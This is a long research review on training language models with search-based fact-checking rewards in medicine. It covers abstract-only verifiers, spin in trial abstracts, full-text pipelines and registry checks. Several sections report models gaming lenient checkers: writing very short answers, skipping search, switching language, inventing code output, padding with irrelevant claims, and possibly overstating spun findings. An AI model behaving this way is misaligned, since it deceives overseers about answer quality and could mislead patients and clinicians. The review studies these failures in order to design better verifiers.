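One abstract rated 0.9 earns a reward of 0.9 × 0.632 = 0.57. Three such abstracts earn 0.9 × 0.950 = 0.86, and a fourth would add only about 0.03. The program scores supporting and refuting papers separately and adds the results, so the model can also earn reward for evidence against its own verdict.

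The formula can lower a report's score for including an ambiguous study. Suppose a report lists one supporting abstract rated 0.9 and another rated 0.4. The second counts as zero in the average, so the score is 0.45 × 0.865 = 0.39. Leaving out the second abstract would raise the score to 0.57. Cautiously worded abstracts are more likely to get middling ratings, so this term probably favours abstracts that make bold claims.

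### What the quotation check can catch

The program checks a quotation by calculating the share of its words that appear in the abstract in the same order. The quotation passes if the share is at least 85%, so a 20-word quotation can pass with three words that don't match. Leaving out words from the abstract doesn't lower the share. If an abstract states that a drug "was not effective", the quotation "was effective" passes with a share of 100%, because both words appear in the right order.

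Even a stricter check would test only whether the report is faithful to the abstract. For example, SciFact's rules would give the label "supported" to the claim that paroxetine is well tolerated by teenagers with depression. If the model lists only the Study 329 abstract and quotes its last sentence, it receives no penalty because the quotation is genuine. If the abstract is rated 0.9 and every query uses "AND", a verdict of "supported" earns 1 + 0.5 + 0.57 = 2.07. The same report with the correct verdict, "refuted", earns 1.07.

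The model does exactly what its trainers' labels reward, so this isn't reward hacking. More training on the same kind of labels would make it better at agreeing with abstracts, including those that misrepresent their papers.

### What the training improved

Wang and colleagues compared the full reward with a simpler one that used only the label.

| Model in BioCheck Agent | Accuracy on SciFact | Accuracy on HealthFC |
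|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, without this training | 81.2% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, before training | 80.1% | 70.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, label reward only | 89.0% | 72.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, full reward | 90.1% | 77.4% |

On SciFact, the extra terms made almost no difference to accuracy, with 172 of 191 verdicts correct under the full reward and 170 under the label alone. The full reward helped more on HealthFC, where 253 of 327 verdicts were correct, compared with 236 under the label alone. The full reward also reduced invented citations and quotations on SciFact by about 20 per 100 reports.

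The HealthFC result matters more because medical experts labeled the claims after weighing the evidence, and the model had not trained on those labels. It suggests that training on abstracts can improve verdicts about the evidence as a whole. But the test left out HealthFC's many undecided claims, where a model that had become overconfident would have lost points.

The evidence ratings improved with either Qwen or GPT-4o as the judge, so the gain isn't specific to one judge. However, both models were given only the abstracts.

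One of the published reports shows how a label can reward an overstatement. The claim that azo food dyes cause attention deficit disorder and hyperactivity in children was labeled "supported". The trained model wrote that the word "cause" did not fully match the evidence, which showed an effect only in some children and at doses above normal consumption, but it answered "supported", matching the label. The untrained model also noted that the effect seemed limited to some children, but it answered "refuted" and was marked wrong. The standard prompt offered only those two verdicts.

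The two reports also listed different evidence against the claim. The untrained model cited a trial in 130 Hong Kong children that found no significant effect of food colourings on behaviour. The trained model cited a survey of Irish children's intake of the additives and a trial of sugar and aspartame that did not test colourings. One pair of reports can't show that the reward caused this difference, but the possibility is worth checking in a larger sample.

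### Rewarding models for supported answers

At least one released medical model learned partly from a search-augmented verifier. The Baichuan-M3 Team (2026) explain in *Baichuan-M3* that they trained their previous model mainly with checklists of what a good answer should include. Once that model met the common criteria, it tended to add rarer clinical details for small gains, which raised the risk of false statements. For the new model, they added a verifier that splits each answer into claims, searches sources such as clinical guidelines, and labels each claim as supported, refuted or uncertain.

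One round of training can produce thousands of claims, so the system stores verdicts and reuses them for claims with the same or similar meaning. This cuts outside searches by about 85%. The team acknowledges that the system can confuse claims with slightly different doses, and uses a separate step to reduce such errors. Reusing verdicts would also repeat any mistake caused by a misleading abstract. If the first check wrongly labels "drug X is well tolerated" as supported, later answers with that claim can earn the same reward without a new search.

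The side effects of search-based rewards are best documented outside medicine. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B with several rewards. One was a language model's rating of the answer's overall quality. Another, VeriScore, was based on how many of the answer's claims were supported by retrieved web pages. Their own reward was 1 if a verifier found no contradiction between the answer and the web pages, and 0 otherwise. The last column of the table gives the trained model's win rate on AlpacaEval, which uses another model to compare the quality of answers.

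| Reward | Incorrect claims in long answers | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% | 54.7% |
| Quality rating by a language model | 65.4% | 55.0% |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.2% |
| No contradiction found | 37.5% | 53.9% |

Using VeriScore as the reward made answers more accurate but less useful. The model learned to add true statements that were irrelevant, or so general that they could hardly be wrong. The contradiction reward mostly avoided this. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while correct claims hardly changed (8.8 to 8.6). But when the researchers relaxed the limit on how far the model could move from its original behaviour, the model earned the reward by writing very short answers.

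The contradiction reward would have a serious weakness if the verifier could read only abstracts. An abstract that doesn't mention harms can't contradict the claim that a drug is well tolerated, so the claim would earn full reward even if the full paper reported serious harms.

Some rewards also favour longer answers. The main reward term in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) is *S* / (1 + *T*), where *T* is the number of claims and *S* is the number that search results support. An answer with 3 supported claims out of 4 scores 0.60, while one with 15 out of 20 scores 0.71, although 75% of the claims are supported in both. Other terms reward detail and relevance.

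In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), Amatya, Setty and colleagues retrained models with this method and four others. None of the retrained models was significantly better overall on a common set of tests than the model it started from. With the *S* / (1 + *T*) method, 36% of biographies contained claims that were supported but irrelevant. Amatya and colleagues ran only a tenth of the published training, so the result is not a fair test of the original method.

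### Side effects in medical training

In *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for medical answers whose claims matched passages from PubMed, textbooks and a clinical reference. They varied only the program that checked the claims. One checker labelled more than 97% of claims as neutral, so it gave the model almost nothing to learn from.

GPT-4o-mini was a much more lenient checker, and the model learned several ways to exploit it. At first, the model wrote very short answers. When asked whether eating psoriasis flakes could cause prion disease, it replied only that this "may not" happen and advised against eating them. After the researchers countered this, the model avoided searching, and later it answered in languages other than English, which the checker's English prompt could not handle properly.

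The share of claims rated as supported was a poor guide to answer quality. With GPT-4o-mini as the checker, 86% of the trained model's claims counted as supported, compared with 54% with a smaller checker trained on medical text. Yet the model trained with the smaller checker gave answers closer to doctors' reference answers (0.600 against 0.591 on a similarity scale). The difference is tiny, and it disappeared once the researchers added enough safeguards to the training with GPT-4o-mini.

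A similar problem arose when models were trained for diagnosis, although the reward was not based on search. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the verifier favoured vague diagnoses that could match many diseases and that models learned to add rare diseases to every case.

*MedAgent-R1* (Chen, Zhang and Cai, 2026) had more success. Its model answers medical questions after searching guidelines, a database of medical facts and PubMed abstracts. The model earns credit for a correct answer only if the passages it cites support every claim in its explanation. A separate program scores the support for each claim, and every score must be above 0.7, so a well-supported claim can't make up for an invented one.

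| Training | Correct answers | Claims uncited or unsupported by their citations |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating example answers | 69.6% | 16.5% |
| Then rewarding correct answers only | 74.6% | 31.8% |
| Then rewarding correct, supported answers | 75.1% | 4.7% |

Rewarding only correct answers nearly doubled the share of unsupported claims. The model often answered from memory and then added citations that looked relevant. Two doctors checked a sample of 300 claims and found a similar gap between the two rewards.

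The doctors compared each claim only with the passage that the model had cited, so the 4.7% can't show how often those sources mislead.

### When overstating pays

None of these studies isolates the effect of spin, but a calculation with invented numbers can show how an abstract-only reward might encourage it. Suppose a model writes about many drug trials and can make either an overstated claim, that the drug works and is safe, or a careful claim about what the full paper found, such as no significant difference in deaths. The verifier reads only the abstract and gives a reward of 1 for "supported" and 0 otherwise.

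| Invented chance of passing | Overstated claim | Careful claim |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract with spin | 80% | 40% |
| Other abstract | 10% | 90% |

When an abstract spins a paper's results, a careful claim often fails the check because the abstract omits the result the claim describes. On these papers, overstated claims receive an average reward of 0.8, compared with 0.4 for careful ones.

If a share *q* of the abstracts have spin, always overstating earns 0.8*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*), or 0.1 + 0.7*q*. Always being careful earns 0.4*q* + 0.9(1 − *q*), or 0.9 − 0.5*q*. The two are equal when 1.2*q* = 0.8, so always overstating earns more only if more than two-thirds of the abstracts have spin.

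But a model gets the most reward by overstating the findings when the abstract has spin and being careful when it doesn't.

| Share of abstracts with spin | Always overstated | Always careful | Overstated only when the abstract has spin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.28 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| 50% | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| 67% | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.82 |

The 25% row is probably the most realistic because it is close to the earlier estimate for heart trials. At that rate, a model that always overstates scores badly, but one that overstates selectively still gets more reward than a careful one.

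GRPO compares answers to the same question, so it would push the model towards overstating findings only where the abstract does. When a question concerns a paper with a spun abstract, the overstated answers usually get higher rewards. Whether the model does the same with new papers depends on whether it can recognise such papers. If it has read the abstract, it can just repeat the conclusion given there, which is easy to learn and requires no concept of spin.

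### Why checking more claims does not help

Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many claims. Suppose a verifier is wrong 40% of the time, whatever the claim. Careful claims then pass 60% of the time and overstated ones 40%, so over enough examples the model still learns that careful claims get more reward on average.

The hypothetical abstract-only verifier is more accurate overall. If a quarter of the abstracts have spin and the model writes equal numbers of careful and overstated claims, only 25% of the verifier's verdicts are wrong. But on spun abstracts, it scores overstated claims 0.4 points higher than careful ones on average. The margin of error on that difference is about 0.12 with 100 claims of each kind about such papers, and about 0.01 with 10,000 of each. The difference stays at 0.4, so more data only gives the model a clearer signal to overstate. Adding more verifiers doesn't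 help if they all read the same abstracts.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested this distinction by training models on arithmetic with verifiers designed to make errors. Random errors slowed learning but hardly changed the final result. Wrongly rejecting correct answers in a certain format had a similar effect, because the model learned to avoid that format. Consistently accepting certain wrong answers did more damage.

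One of these verifiers accepted any answer close enough to the right one. The models stopped improving early because almost everything they wrote earned the reward. The researchers then halved the accepted range, so that the verifier accepted errors only above the right answer, or only below it. It initially accepted fewer wrong answers, but training went worse, especially for one of the two models. A fact checker that relies on an abstract with spin makes a similar one-sided error, because it accepts claims that are too favourable and rejects accurate ones.

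In another run, the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model learned to write code and make up the code's output, and its real accuracy fell almost to zero. When the word was "Certainly", the model mostly added it to correct working, and its accuracy plateaued at a lower level. These outcomes depended on which behaviour the error encouraged, and the verifier's error rate at the start of training did not predict them.

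Arithmetic is much simpler than medical writing, but it let Egashira and colleagues measure true accuracy throughout. They also tried periodically replacing the faulty verifier with a perfect one. Doing this every tenth step mostly repaired the milder failures, but the "python" run needed it every second step. Medicine has no perfect verifier, though experts reading full papers could occasionally stand in for one.

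### An imperfect verifier may still be better than none

The alternatives to using an abstract-only verifier as the reward also have problems. Training Qwen3-8B on a general quality rating made its long answers less accurate. When Chen, Asai and colleagues corrected a factual error in one answer, the rating rose by only 0.1 on a 10-point scale. In training for medical tasks, rewarding correct answers alone led to far more unsupported claims than also checking the citations.

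Human approval isn't clearly a better reward than the verdict. Earlier research cited by Amatya and colleagues found that training on people's preferences can make models less factual. A doctor who rates an answer after reading only the abstract also lacks the safety data that the abstract omits, and spin can sway doctors too.

The argument for using the verdict as a reward is strong for invented claims, because checking the abstract can often expose them. In the MedAgent-R1 experiment, checking citations removed about 27 unsupported claims per 100. Even if the abstract were misleading for 10 claims in every 100, and training made the model overstate all 10, the check would still prevent more errors than it caused.

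But the errors that remain would be harder to notice, and they would cluster in trials with disappointing results or unreported harms, where a wrong answer can affect treatment. An abstract-only reward is therefore a reasonable way to teach a model not to invent evidence, but a poor way to teach it how strongly to recommend a drug.

### Has any model learned to exploit abstracts?

No published experiment seems to have shown a model learning to exploit abstract-only verification, or to have tested for it directly. Chen, Zhang and Cai looked for three ways their model might game the reward: searching for text that restates its answer, making vaguer claims, and copying the evidence. They found no sign of a serious problem, but none of these checks compares a claim with the full paper. They acknowledge that their measure may miss misleading emphasis and omitted caveats.

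Developers could start by auditing the verifier before any training. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* for models that explain why a computer system allowed or blocked a request. They could calculate exactly which reasons mattered, so they knew the true quality of every explanation. They gave each verifier pairs of explanations and measured how often it preferred the worse one, counting a tie as half.

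One verifier, which checked only whether the listed reasons were sufficient, scored the worse explanation higher 21% of the time. It could not detect unnecessary reasons, so the model learned to list almost everything. By the end of training, the verifier gave the model's explanations an average score of 0.94, but their true quality had fallen from 0.73 to 0.67. With an exact reward, true quality rose to 0.87. Verifiers that made errors but still mostly scored the better explanation higher did no harm.

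For abstracts, the audit would use pairs of claims about the same trial, one careful and one overstated, which experts had checked against the full paper. In the invented example, the verifier would prefer the overstated claim 70% of the time on abstracts with spin and 10% of the time on those without. The audit should report the two groups separately, because the average would be only 25% if a quarter of the abstracts had spin.

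A full test would train two copies of the same model on the same questions. One would get its reward from a verifier that reads only abstracts, and the other from the same verifier with the full papers, supplements and any correction notices. Experts would then grade both copies' answers about new trials against the full evidence, without knowing which copy wrote each answer. These trials would include successful ones with accurate abstracts.

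If the copy trained on abstracts overstated findings more often than the other copy when the abstract had spin, but did about as well when it didn't, the reward would be the likely cause. Training a third copy with the same number of wrong verdicts, placed at random, would show whether the direction of the errors mattered or only their number.

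## How much do full text and other checks improve the verdict?

In published tests, opening the full paper has usually changed verifiers' scores by only a few points. Full text helps most when the abstract doesn't address the claim. When the abstract is misleading, many pipelines never open the paper, and the paper itself sometimes omits the decisive data.

### How DeepSciVerify decides when to open a paper

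DeepSciVerify, a pipeline that Sadeghi and colleagues introduced in May 2026, checks whether a cited paper supports a claim. A language model extracts the title, DOI and other identifiers from the citation, and the pipeline uses them to find the abstract. GPT-5.4 then compares the claim with the abstract. If the result is "supports" or "contradicts", the pipeline returns it and stops. It looks for the full text only if the result is "not enough information".

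In symbols, with *c* for the claim, *a* for the abstract and *p* for passages from the paper:

verdict = *f*₁(*c*, *a*), unless that is "not enough information"; then verdict = *f*₂(*c*, *p*)

To choose the passages, the program divides the paper into chunks and converts the claim and each chunk into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It keeps at most two chunks, the ones with numbers closest to the claim's. GPT-4 reads these passages together with the abstract, with instructions not to let the abstract override them. If the passages don't settle the claim either, the verdict remains "not enough information".

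The pipeline uses GPT-5.4 first because it is cautious, and GPT-4 second because its accuracy was more even across the three labels. GPT-5.4 tends to label claims as undecided even when the abstract supports them, but in the first stage this only means that the program opens a paper it didn't need. It recognised 81% of the claims that the abstract left open. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is not part of the pipeline, has the opposite bias. It recognised only 56% of those claims and labelled 34% as supported. Such mistakes would end the check, so with Claude in the first stage, 44% of the open claims would never reach the full text.

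Sadeghi and colleagues also had each model do both stages by itself. The table gives Micro-F1, essentially the percentage of correct verdicts, on the 91 test claims from SciTance.

| Model | Abstract only | Full text if the abstract is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82.2 | 81.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.4 | 79.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.4 | 75.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| DeepSciVerify (GPT-5.4, then GPT-4) | – | 86.7 |

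DeepSciVerify beat the best abstract-only model by 4.5 points, but full text alone doesn't explain the gain. Of the four models given full text, GPT-4 did slightly worse, two gained less than two points, and only the most cautious improved much. The method of choosing passages also mattered. When a language model picked them instead, the pipeline scored 83.3 and more often returned "supports" for claims that should have stayed undecided.

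With 91 claims, a difference of 4.5 points is about four verdicts. The margin of error on the 86.7 figure is roughly 7 points either way, so the ranking could easily change in a larger test.

### What happened to the 30 claims that went further

The first stage settled 61 of the 91 claims (67%), and 57 of those verdicts matched the benchmark. Of the 30 claims that went on to the second stage, 20 changed verdict, 13 of them correctly, and 10 stayed at "not enough information", 9 of them correctly.

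Some of those seven may be right about the full paper, because SciTance's labels describe only the abstract. Sadeghi and colleagues attribute the seven to noise in the passages or in how the model read them. Experts would have to read the seven papers to tell the two explanations apart.

For the same reason, some of the 57 apparent successes may be wrong about the paper.

Under this rule, a cautious model checking a claim about prasugrel in patients who have had a stroke should find the abstract insufficient. The pipeline would then open the paper and might find the subgroup analysis discussed earlier. But the Study 329 abstract seems to settle the claim that paroxetine is well tolerated by teenagers, so the pipeline would stop before reaching the serious adverse events. GPT-5.4's caution about incomplete abstracts does not prevent errors when an abstract states a wrong conclusion with confidence.

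Even if the pipeline opened the full text of Study 329, it might pick the wrong passages. The text most similar to "paroxetine is well tolerated" is probably the paper's statement of that conclusion, not the paragraph that counts psychiatric events. A search for "serious adverse events in each group" would be more likely to find that paragraph.

DeepSciVerify also rejects any full-text document that begins with words such as "erratum" or "retraction notice", so that it doesn't use a notice in place of the paper. The pipeline has no separate step for checking whether a paper has been retracted, so it would need the retraction lookup described earlier.

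### Full text also helps find the paper

If a trial's abstract doesn't mention kidney injury, a search of abstracts for kidney injury may not find the trial. Wang, Shaulsky and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Literature Retrieval for a Model Organism*, measured this effect in basic biology. They took 1,656 short statements from dictyBase, a database about the social amoeba *Dictyostelium* in which curators cite a paper for each statement. They tested whether a search program could find the cited paper among 20,447 articles.

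A language model, Llama 3.3, compared each statement with its cited abstract. The abstract supported the statement in detail in 816 of 1,857 pairs, supported only its core in 654, and was insufficient in the other 387 (21%). These labels are approximate because no expert reviewed them.

For 350 statements with an insufficient abstract, the team had the full text of a cited paper. When the program searched only abstracts, the cited paper was among the first 1,000 results for 78% of them. Adding passages from the full texts raised this to 97%. The paper's final rank improved for 46.6% of these statements and worsened for 8.0%. One statement was that amoebae without the gene *gefE* are less sensitive to a signalling molecule called DIF. The cited paper's abstract omits this, and the paper rose from 54th to first once the program could search its full text.

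These figures measure search rankings, not verdicts. They also come from claims about amoeba genes, for which curators often cite a paper for a small detail, while health claims more often concern a trial's main result. Ranking also remained difficult for these statements, whose average score rose from 0.16 to 0.39 on a scale where 1 means the cited paper always comes first. Statements that the abstract supported in detail scored 0.84.

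Some questions are nearly impossible to answer without the full text. *LitQA2* is a set of 199 biology questions whose answers are not in the source paper's abstract. *EMBL AI LIBRARIAN* (2026) describes a tool that searches Europe PMC, a free literature database, and returns relevant sentences from abstracts and open-access papers. GPT-5.4 correctly answered 18% of 91 LitQA2 questions from memory, 70% with ordinary web search and 79% with this tool.

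The test used only 91 questions because the tool could not fetch the source papers for the other 108. Europe PMC labeled 141 of the 199 papers as having full text, but 50 of those were not available in the format the tool needs. If the 108 excluded questions counted as failures, the tool's accuracy on the whole set would be about 36%. The tool also ignores figures and supplementary files, where many trials' longer safety tables appear.

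The same tool raised an existing claim checker's agreement with experts from 75% to 80% on 419 claims about how proteins interact. The checker already read full papers but did better with selected sentences, which fits Sadeghi and colleagues' finding that the choice of passages matters as much as access to them.

More text can also make a model's output worse. *Abstracts or full text?* (2026) reviews work on summarising biomedical papers for lay readers. One system in the review scored better on factual accuracy with abstracts than with full papers, on two datasets. Like the gene summaries discussed earlier, lay summaries mostly need the main finding, so this result is a poor guide to claims about side effects.

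### Auditing the study as well as the claim

A verifier can read the full paper and still trust a bad study. *VERIRAG* (Mohole, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tried to prevent this with an 11-point checklist. A language model reads each paper's full text and notes, for example, whether participant numbers are consistent, how the investigators handled missing data, and whether they planned the subgroup analyses in advance. For each claim, it then classifies the paper as supporting or refuting and marks every applicable check as pass (1), uncertain (0.5) or fail (0).

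A paper's weight is its average mark, reduced if its text repeats that of other papers. Let *S* be the total weight of the supporting papers and *R* that of the refuting ones. If no paper is neutral, the claim's score simplifies to:

(*S* + λ) / (*S* + *R* + 2λ)

The constant λ keeps the score away from 0 and 1 when there is little evidence. The claim passes if its score exceeds a threshold, which is between 0.5 and 0.95 and is higher for bolder claims.

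If λ is 0.1, a supporting paper has a weight of 0.5 and a refuting paper has a weight of 0.9, the score is 0.6 / 1.6 = 0.38, and the claim fails. Without the refuting paper, the score would be 0.6 / 0.7 = 0.86, although the supporting paper passed only half its checks. The audit therefore works best when the search finds evidence on both sides.

Mohole and colleagues tested the system on 100 claims drawn from retracted papers, using four sets of evidence. Its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for valid and invalid claims, ranged from 0.53 to 0.65. On each set, the best of four rival methods scored 0.10 to 0.14 lower. One rival, an adaptation of FLARE, first read selected passages and could then request one full paper. It scored between 0.32 and 0.49, so the option to read a full paper did not help much by itself.

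These scores are less impressive than they look because only about 1 claim in 21 was valid. A program that called every claim invalid would be right 95% of the time and have a macro-F1 of about 0.49, which is higher than nearly all the rivals' scores and not far below VERIRAG's lowest. The test also had only about five valid claims, too few to estimate how often the audit would reject good research.

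That risk seems real. In one case, VERIRAG correctly rejected a claim about rats with high blood pressure because the paper had no sample size calculation, no account of missing data and no check for outliers, but many sound laboratory papers lack these too. Since the first set of evidence contained only retracted papers, looking up their retraction status would have flagged them all.

One of VERIRAG's errors is closer to the problem of spin. It accepted the claim that low oxygen causes inflammation "in all plaque phenotypes" (every type of artery deposit studied) on the basis of the authors' description of a chart, but the chart showed no significant response in early plaques. None of the 11 checks tests whether the authors' conclusion matches their primary result, or whether that outcome is the one they originally planned.

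### Do clinicians use the full paper?

If doctors judged treatments as well from abstracts as from full papers, there would be less reason to build verifiers that read more than the abstract. The experiments on spin don't settle whether they do, because they compared two versions of an abstract and never gave anyone the full paper. Yavchitz and colleagues came closer by having one pair of assessors read the full article, but the other pair read a press release instead of an abstract.

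*Do Cochrane summaries help student midwives understand the findings* reports a trial in which 813 midwifery students read either the abstracts or the plain-language summaries of two Cochrane reviews. For the review with a clear finding, 59.6% of the abstract readers and 64.2% of the summary readers chose the statement that best described it. For the review with an uncertain finding, the shares were 42.7% and 39.3%, so more than half of each group misread it. Neither difference between the groups was significant. No group read the full reviews, so the trial shows only that the two short versions worked about equally well.

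Doctors who have access to a full paper don't always read it. In *Attitude and behaviour of Dutch Otorhinolaryngologists to Evidence Based Medicine*, a survey of 68 ear, nose and throat doctors, 88% could open full articles at work. Of the 34 who had searched the literature in the previous two weeks, one (3%) always read the whole article, and half often read parts of it. The respondents said about half of their searches influenced their practice.

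A verifier with access to the full text should be able to read more of the paper than many doctors do. Whether it reaches a better verdict depends on what the paper contains.

### CLASS, where the full paper was not enough

Main texts often repeat the abstract's spin, but a careful reader can usually check it against the results tables. This check fails if the paper leaves out the results that matter. The best-known example is CLASS, a trial of the painkiller celecoxib (Celebrex) funded by the drug's maker, Pharmacia, and published in *JAMA* in September 2000.

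Older painkillers such as ibuprofen and diclofenac can cause stomach ulcers, and the hope was that celecoxib would be safer. A paper on the drug concluded that it was associated with fewer symptomatic ulcers and ulcer complications combined. Jüni, Rutjes and Dieppe (2002), in *Are selective COX 2 inhibitors superior to traditional non steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs?*, used documents from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to compare that paper with the study's original plans.

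| | Original plan | Published paper |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Two trials, one against ibuprofen and one against diclofenac | One trial with three groups |
| Main outcome | Ulcer complications (bleeding, perforation or obstruction) | Ulcer complications and symptomatic ulcers |
| Follow-up | Up to 15 months in one trial and 12 in the other | First six months |

The plan also allowed the investigators to claim a difference only if celecoxib had significantly fewer ulcer complications than the two older drugs combined and than each separately. Under the planned analysis, the groups had similar numbers of complications. Almost all the complications in the second half of the trials occurred in people taking celecoxib.

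PHARMAC (2002), the agency that decides which medicines New Zealand funds, reports 11 serious stomach and gut events on celecoxib and 20 on the other drugs at six months, and 20 and 24 by the end. With about 4,000 people in each group, the risk ratio rises from 0.55 at six months to 0.83 by the end (95% confidence interval roughly 0.46 to 1.5). The full data are compatible with a large benefit, no benefit or some harm.

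The investigators had the results from the longer follow-up when they submitted the paper, but did not mention them in the paper or report them to *JAMA*. They later argued that the results from the later months were misleading because many patients with stomach problems had dropped out of the groups on older drugs. Jüni and colleagues rejected this explanation because patients had dropped out at a steady rate, with no jump after six months.

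A verifier checking the claim "celecoxib causes fewer ulcers and ulcer complications than older painkillers" would return "supported" from the abstract, and very likely from the full paper too, even if it read every table. But the planned analysis did not show fewer complications on celecoxib, so a claim about complications alone should get "not enough information", and the claim "CLASS found fewer ulcer complications on celecoxib over the whole trial" should be refuted.

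The correction was public but hard to notice. An FDA advisory committee discussed the drug on February 7–8, 2001, five months after the paper appeared. The agenda included testimony from the advocacy group Public Citizen, *Celecoxib (Celebrex) & Rofecoxib (Vioxx)* (Wolfe and Sasich, 2001), which began with the lack of a significant reduction in stomach and gut harm. *The Washington Post* covered the discrepancy that August, and *JAMA* printed two critical letters in November. Meanwhile, buyers had ordered about 30,000 reprints of the original paper. When Jüni and colleagues asked 58 doctors at a workshop in December 2001, most did not know about the problem.

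### Registries and regulators as free sources

Trial registries and drug regulators publish free documents that can supply what a paper leaves out. A registry such as ClinicalTrials.gov has an entry for each trial, normally with its planned primary outcome and length of follow-up. For many drug trials, US law also requires the sponsor to post results, including a table of serious adverse events. When a company applies to sell a drug or change its label, FDA staff review the trial data, and the agency publishes many of these reviews along with the approved label.

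A registry entry is easier for a program to use. The verifier takes the registration number from the abstract or the PubMed record, looks up the planned primary outcome and checks whether the abstract reports it. If the planned outcome was ulcer complications over a year but the abstract describes all ulcers over six months, the verifier can detect the change without opening a paywalled paper. CLASS ended before registration became routine, so this check would not have been available for it.

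Regulators' documents have filled important gaps in published papers. *Reporting bias in medical research* describes VIGOR, a trial of the related painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) in more than 8,000 patients. The 2000 paper attributed the difference in heart attacks to a protective effect of the comparison drug, naproxen. In 2002, an analysis that included unpublished FDA data found that serious cardiovascular events caused by blood clots were significantly more common in patients on rofecoxib. The free FDA label for prasugrel gives the stroke rates missing from the trial's abstract and includes a boxed warning. A verifier could use the label, without the paper, to refute the claim about patients with a previous stroke.

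These cases became known because the regulator had information that the paper lacked, so they can't show how often a lookup would help with an ordinary trial. Estimating that would require comparing a random sample of trials with their registry entries and regulatory reviews, outcome by outcome.

Registry entries and regulatory reviews both have gaps. Sponsors fill in registry entries themselves, and some entries have no results or describe the primary outcome too vaguely to check. Investigators can also edit an entry after the trial begins, so a verifier should read the earliest version. Regulatory reviews cover only the trials that companies submit, so they leave out most research on diets (such as PREDIMED), exercise and surgery, as well as many trials of drugs already on the market.

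Reviews can also be hard to find and read. The review by Witter, an FDA medical officer, has a chapter on CLASS, but it is long and filed under an application number rather than the trial's name. One copy is in an online collection of sample files for testing text-extraction software. A search tool built around PubMed would not find the review.

### Choosing the source by type of claim

DeepSciVerify uses the abstract to decide whether to open the paper. It would be safer to consider the type of claim as well, because abstracts are much better evidence for some types than for others.

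| Type of claim | When to accept the abstract | What to check otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | It identifies the primary outcome, gives the result with a confidence interval, and the claim matches | Registry entry, then the paper's results |
| Safety | Almost never for "supported"; a clearly reported harm may be enough to refute | Adverse event tables, supplements, registry results, drug label |
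| Subgroup | Almost never | Planned analyses, tests for interaction, drug label |

If a claim belongs to more than one row, the verifier should split it before checking. If the verifier can't obtain the extra source, it should return "not enough information" instead of relying on the abstract's favourable conclusion. Otherwise, when the source is paywalled, it would mark safety claims as supported without checking them.

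Opening more papers will also introduce errors. Suppose the second stage corrects 70% of the verdicts that were wrong because of a misleading abstract, but changes 10% of the correct verdicts to incorrect ones. If a share *m* of the extra papers have misleading abstracts, the number of correct verdicts rises only if 0.7*m* is greater than 0.1(1 − *m*), so *m* must exceed 12.5%.

Efficacy claims probably pass that test when the abstract doesn't give the primary result. In the heart trials discussed earlier, about one in four favourable conclusions came from a trial that had failed on its primary outcome. That share should be higher when the abstract omits the primary result. It should be much lower when the abstract reports a clearly significant primary outcome, and opening the paper may then not be worthwhile.

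For safety claims, whether checking is worthwhile depends on how bad it is to miss a harm. In Bernal-Delgado and Fisher's sample, 6% of the abstracts that did not mention harm came from papers with a statistically significant harm, which is below the threshold of one in eight. But if wrongly calling a drug safe is at least 2.5 times as bad as wrongly doubting it, the threshold falls to about 5% or lower, and checking becomes worthwhile. For most drugs, that seems a modest weight to give a missed harm.

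Looking beyond the abstract adds a manageable amount of work. Suppose that 60 of 100 claims concern efficacy, 30 safety and 10 subgroups, and that a third of the efficacy abstracts lack the primary result. The verifier would look beyond the abstract for those 20 efficacy claims and all 40 safety and subgroup claims, 60 in total, compared with 33 at DeepSciVerify's rate. At 10,000 tokens per paper, that is 600,000 tokens instead of 330,000, and fewer if a registry entry or a label settles some claims. In Sadeghi and colleagues' test, fetching the full text took about two seconds for the median paper, but almost a minute or longer for one in twenty.

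Availability is a bigger constraint. DeepSciVerify found full text for 80.8% of 412 papers, and a quarter of those texts came from a language model's web search after the standard sources had failed. The gene study found full text for only 46% of its papers. At those rates, full text would be available for between 28 and 48 of the 60 papers, and the remaining claims would need another source or stay undecided.

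None of the systems described above chooses its sources this way, so their scores don't show how well the rule would work. The calculation depends most on the 70% and 10% figures, which are guesses. Researchers could measure both by running DeepSciVerify twice on the same clinical claims, once with its own rule and once with this one, and having experts grade the verdicts against the full evidence. They should also prompt both versions to identify the primary outcome, since this takes almost no extra work and may catch some spin before the program opens any paper.
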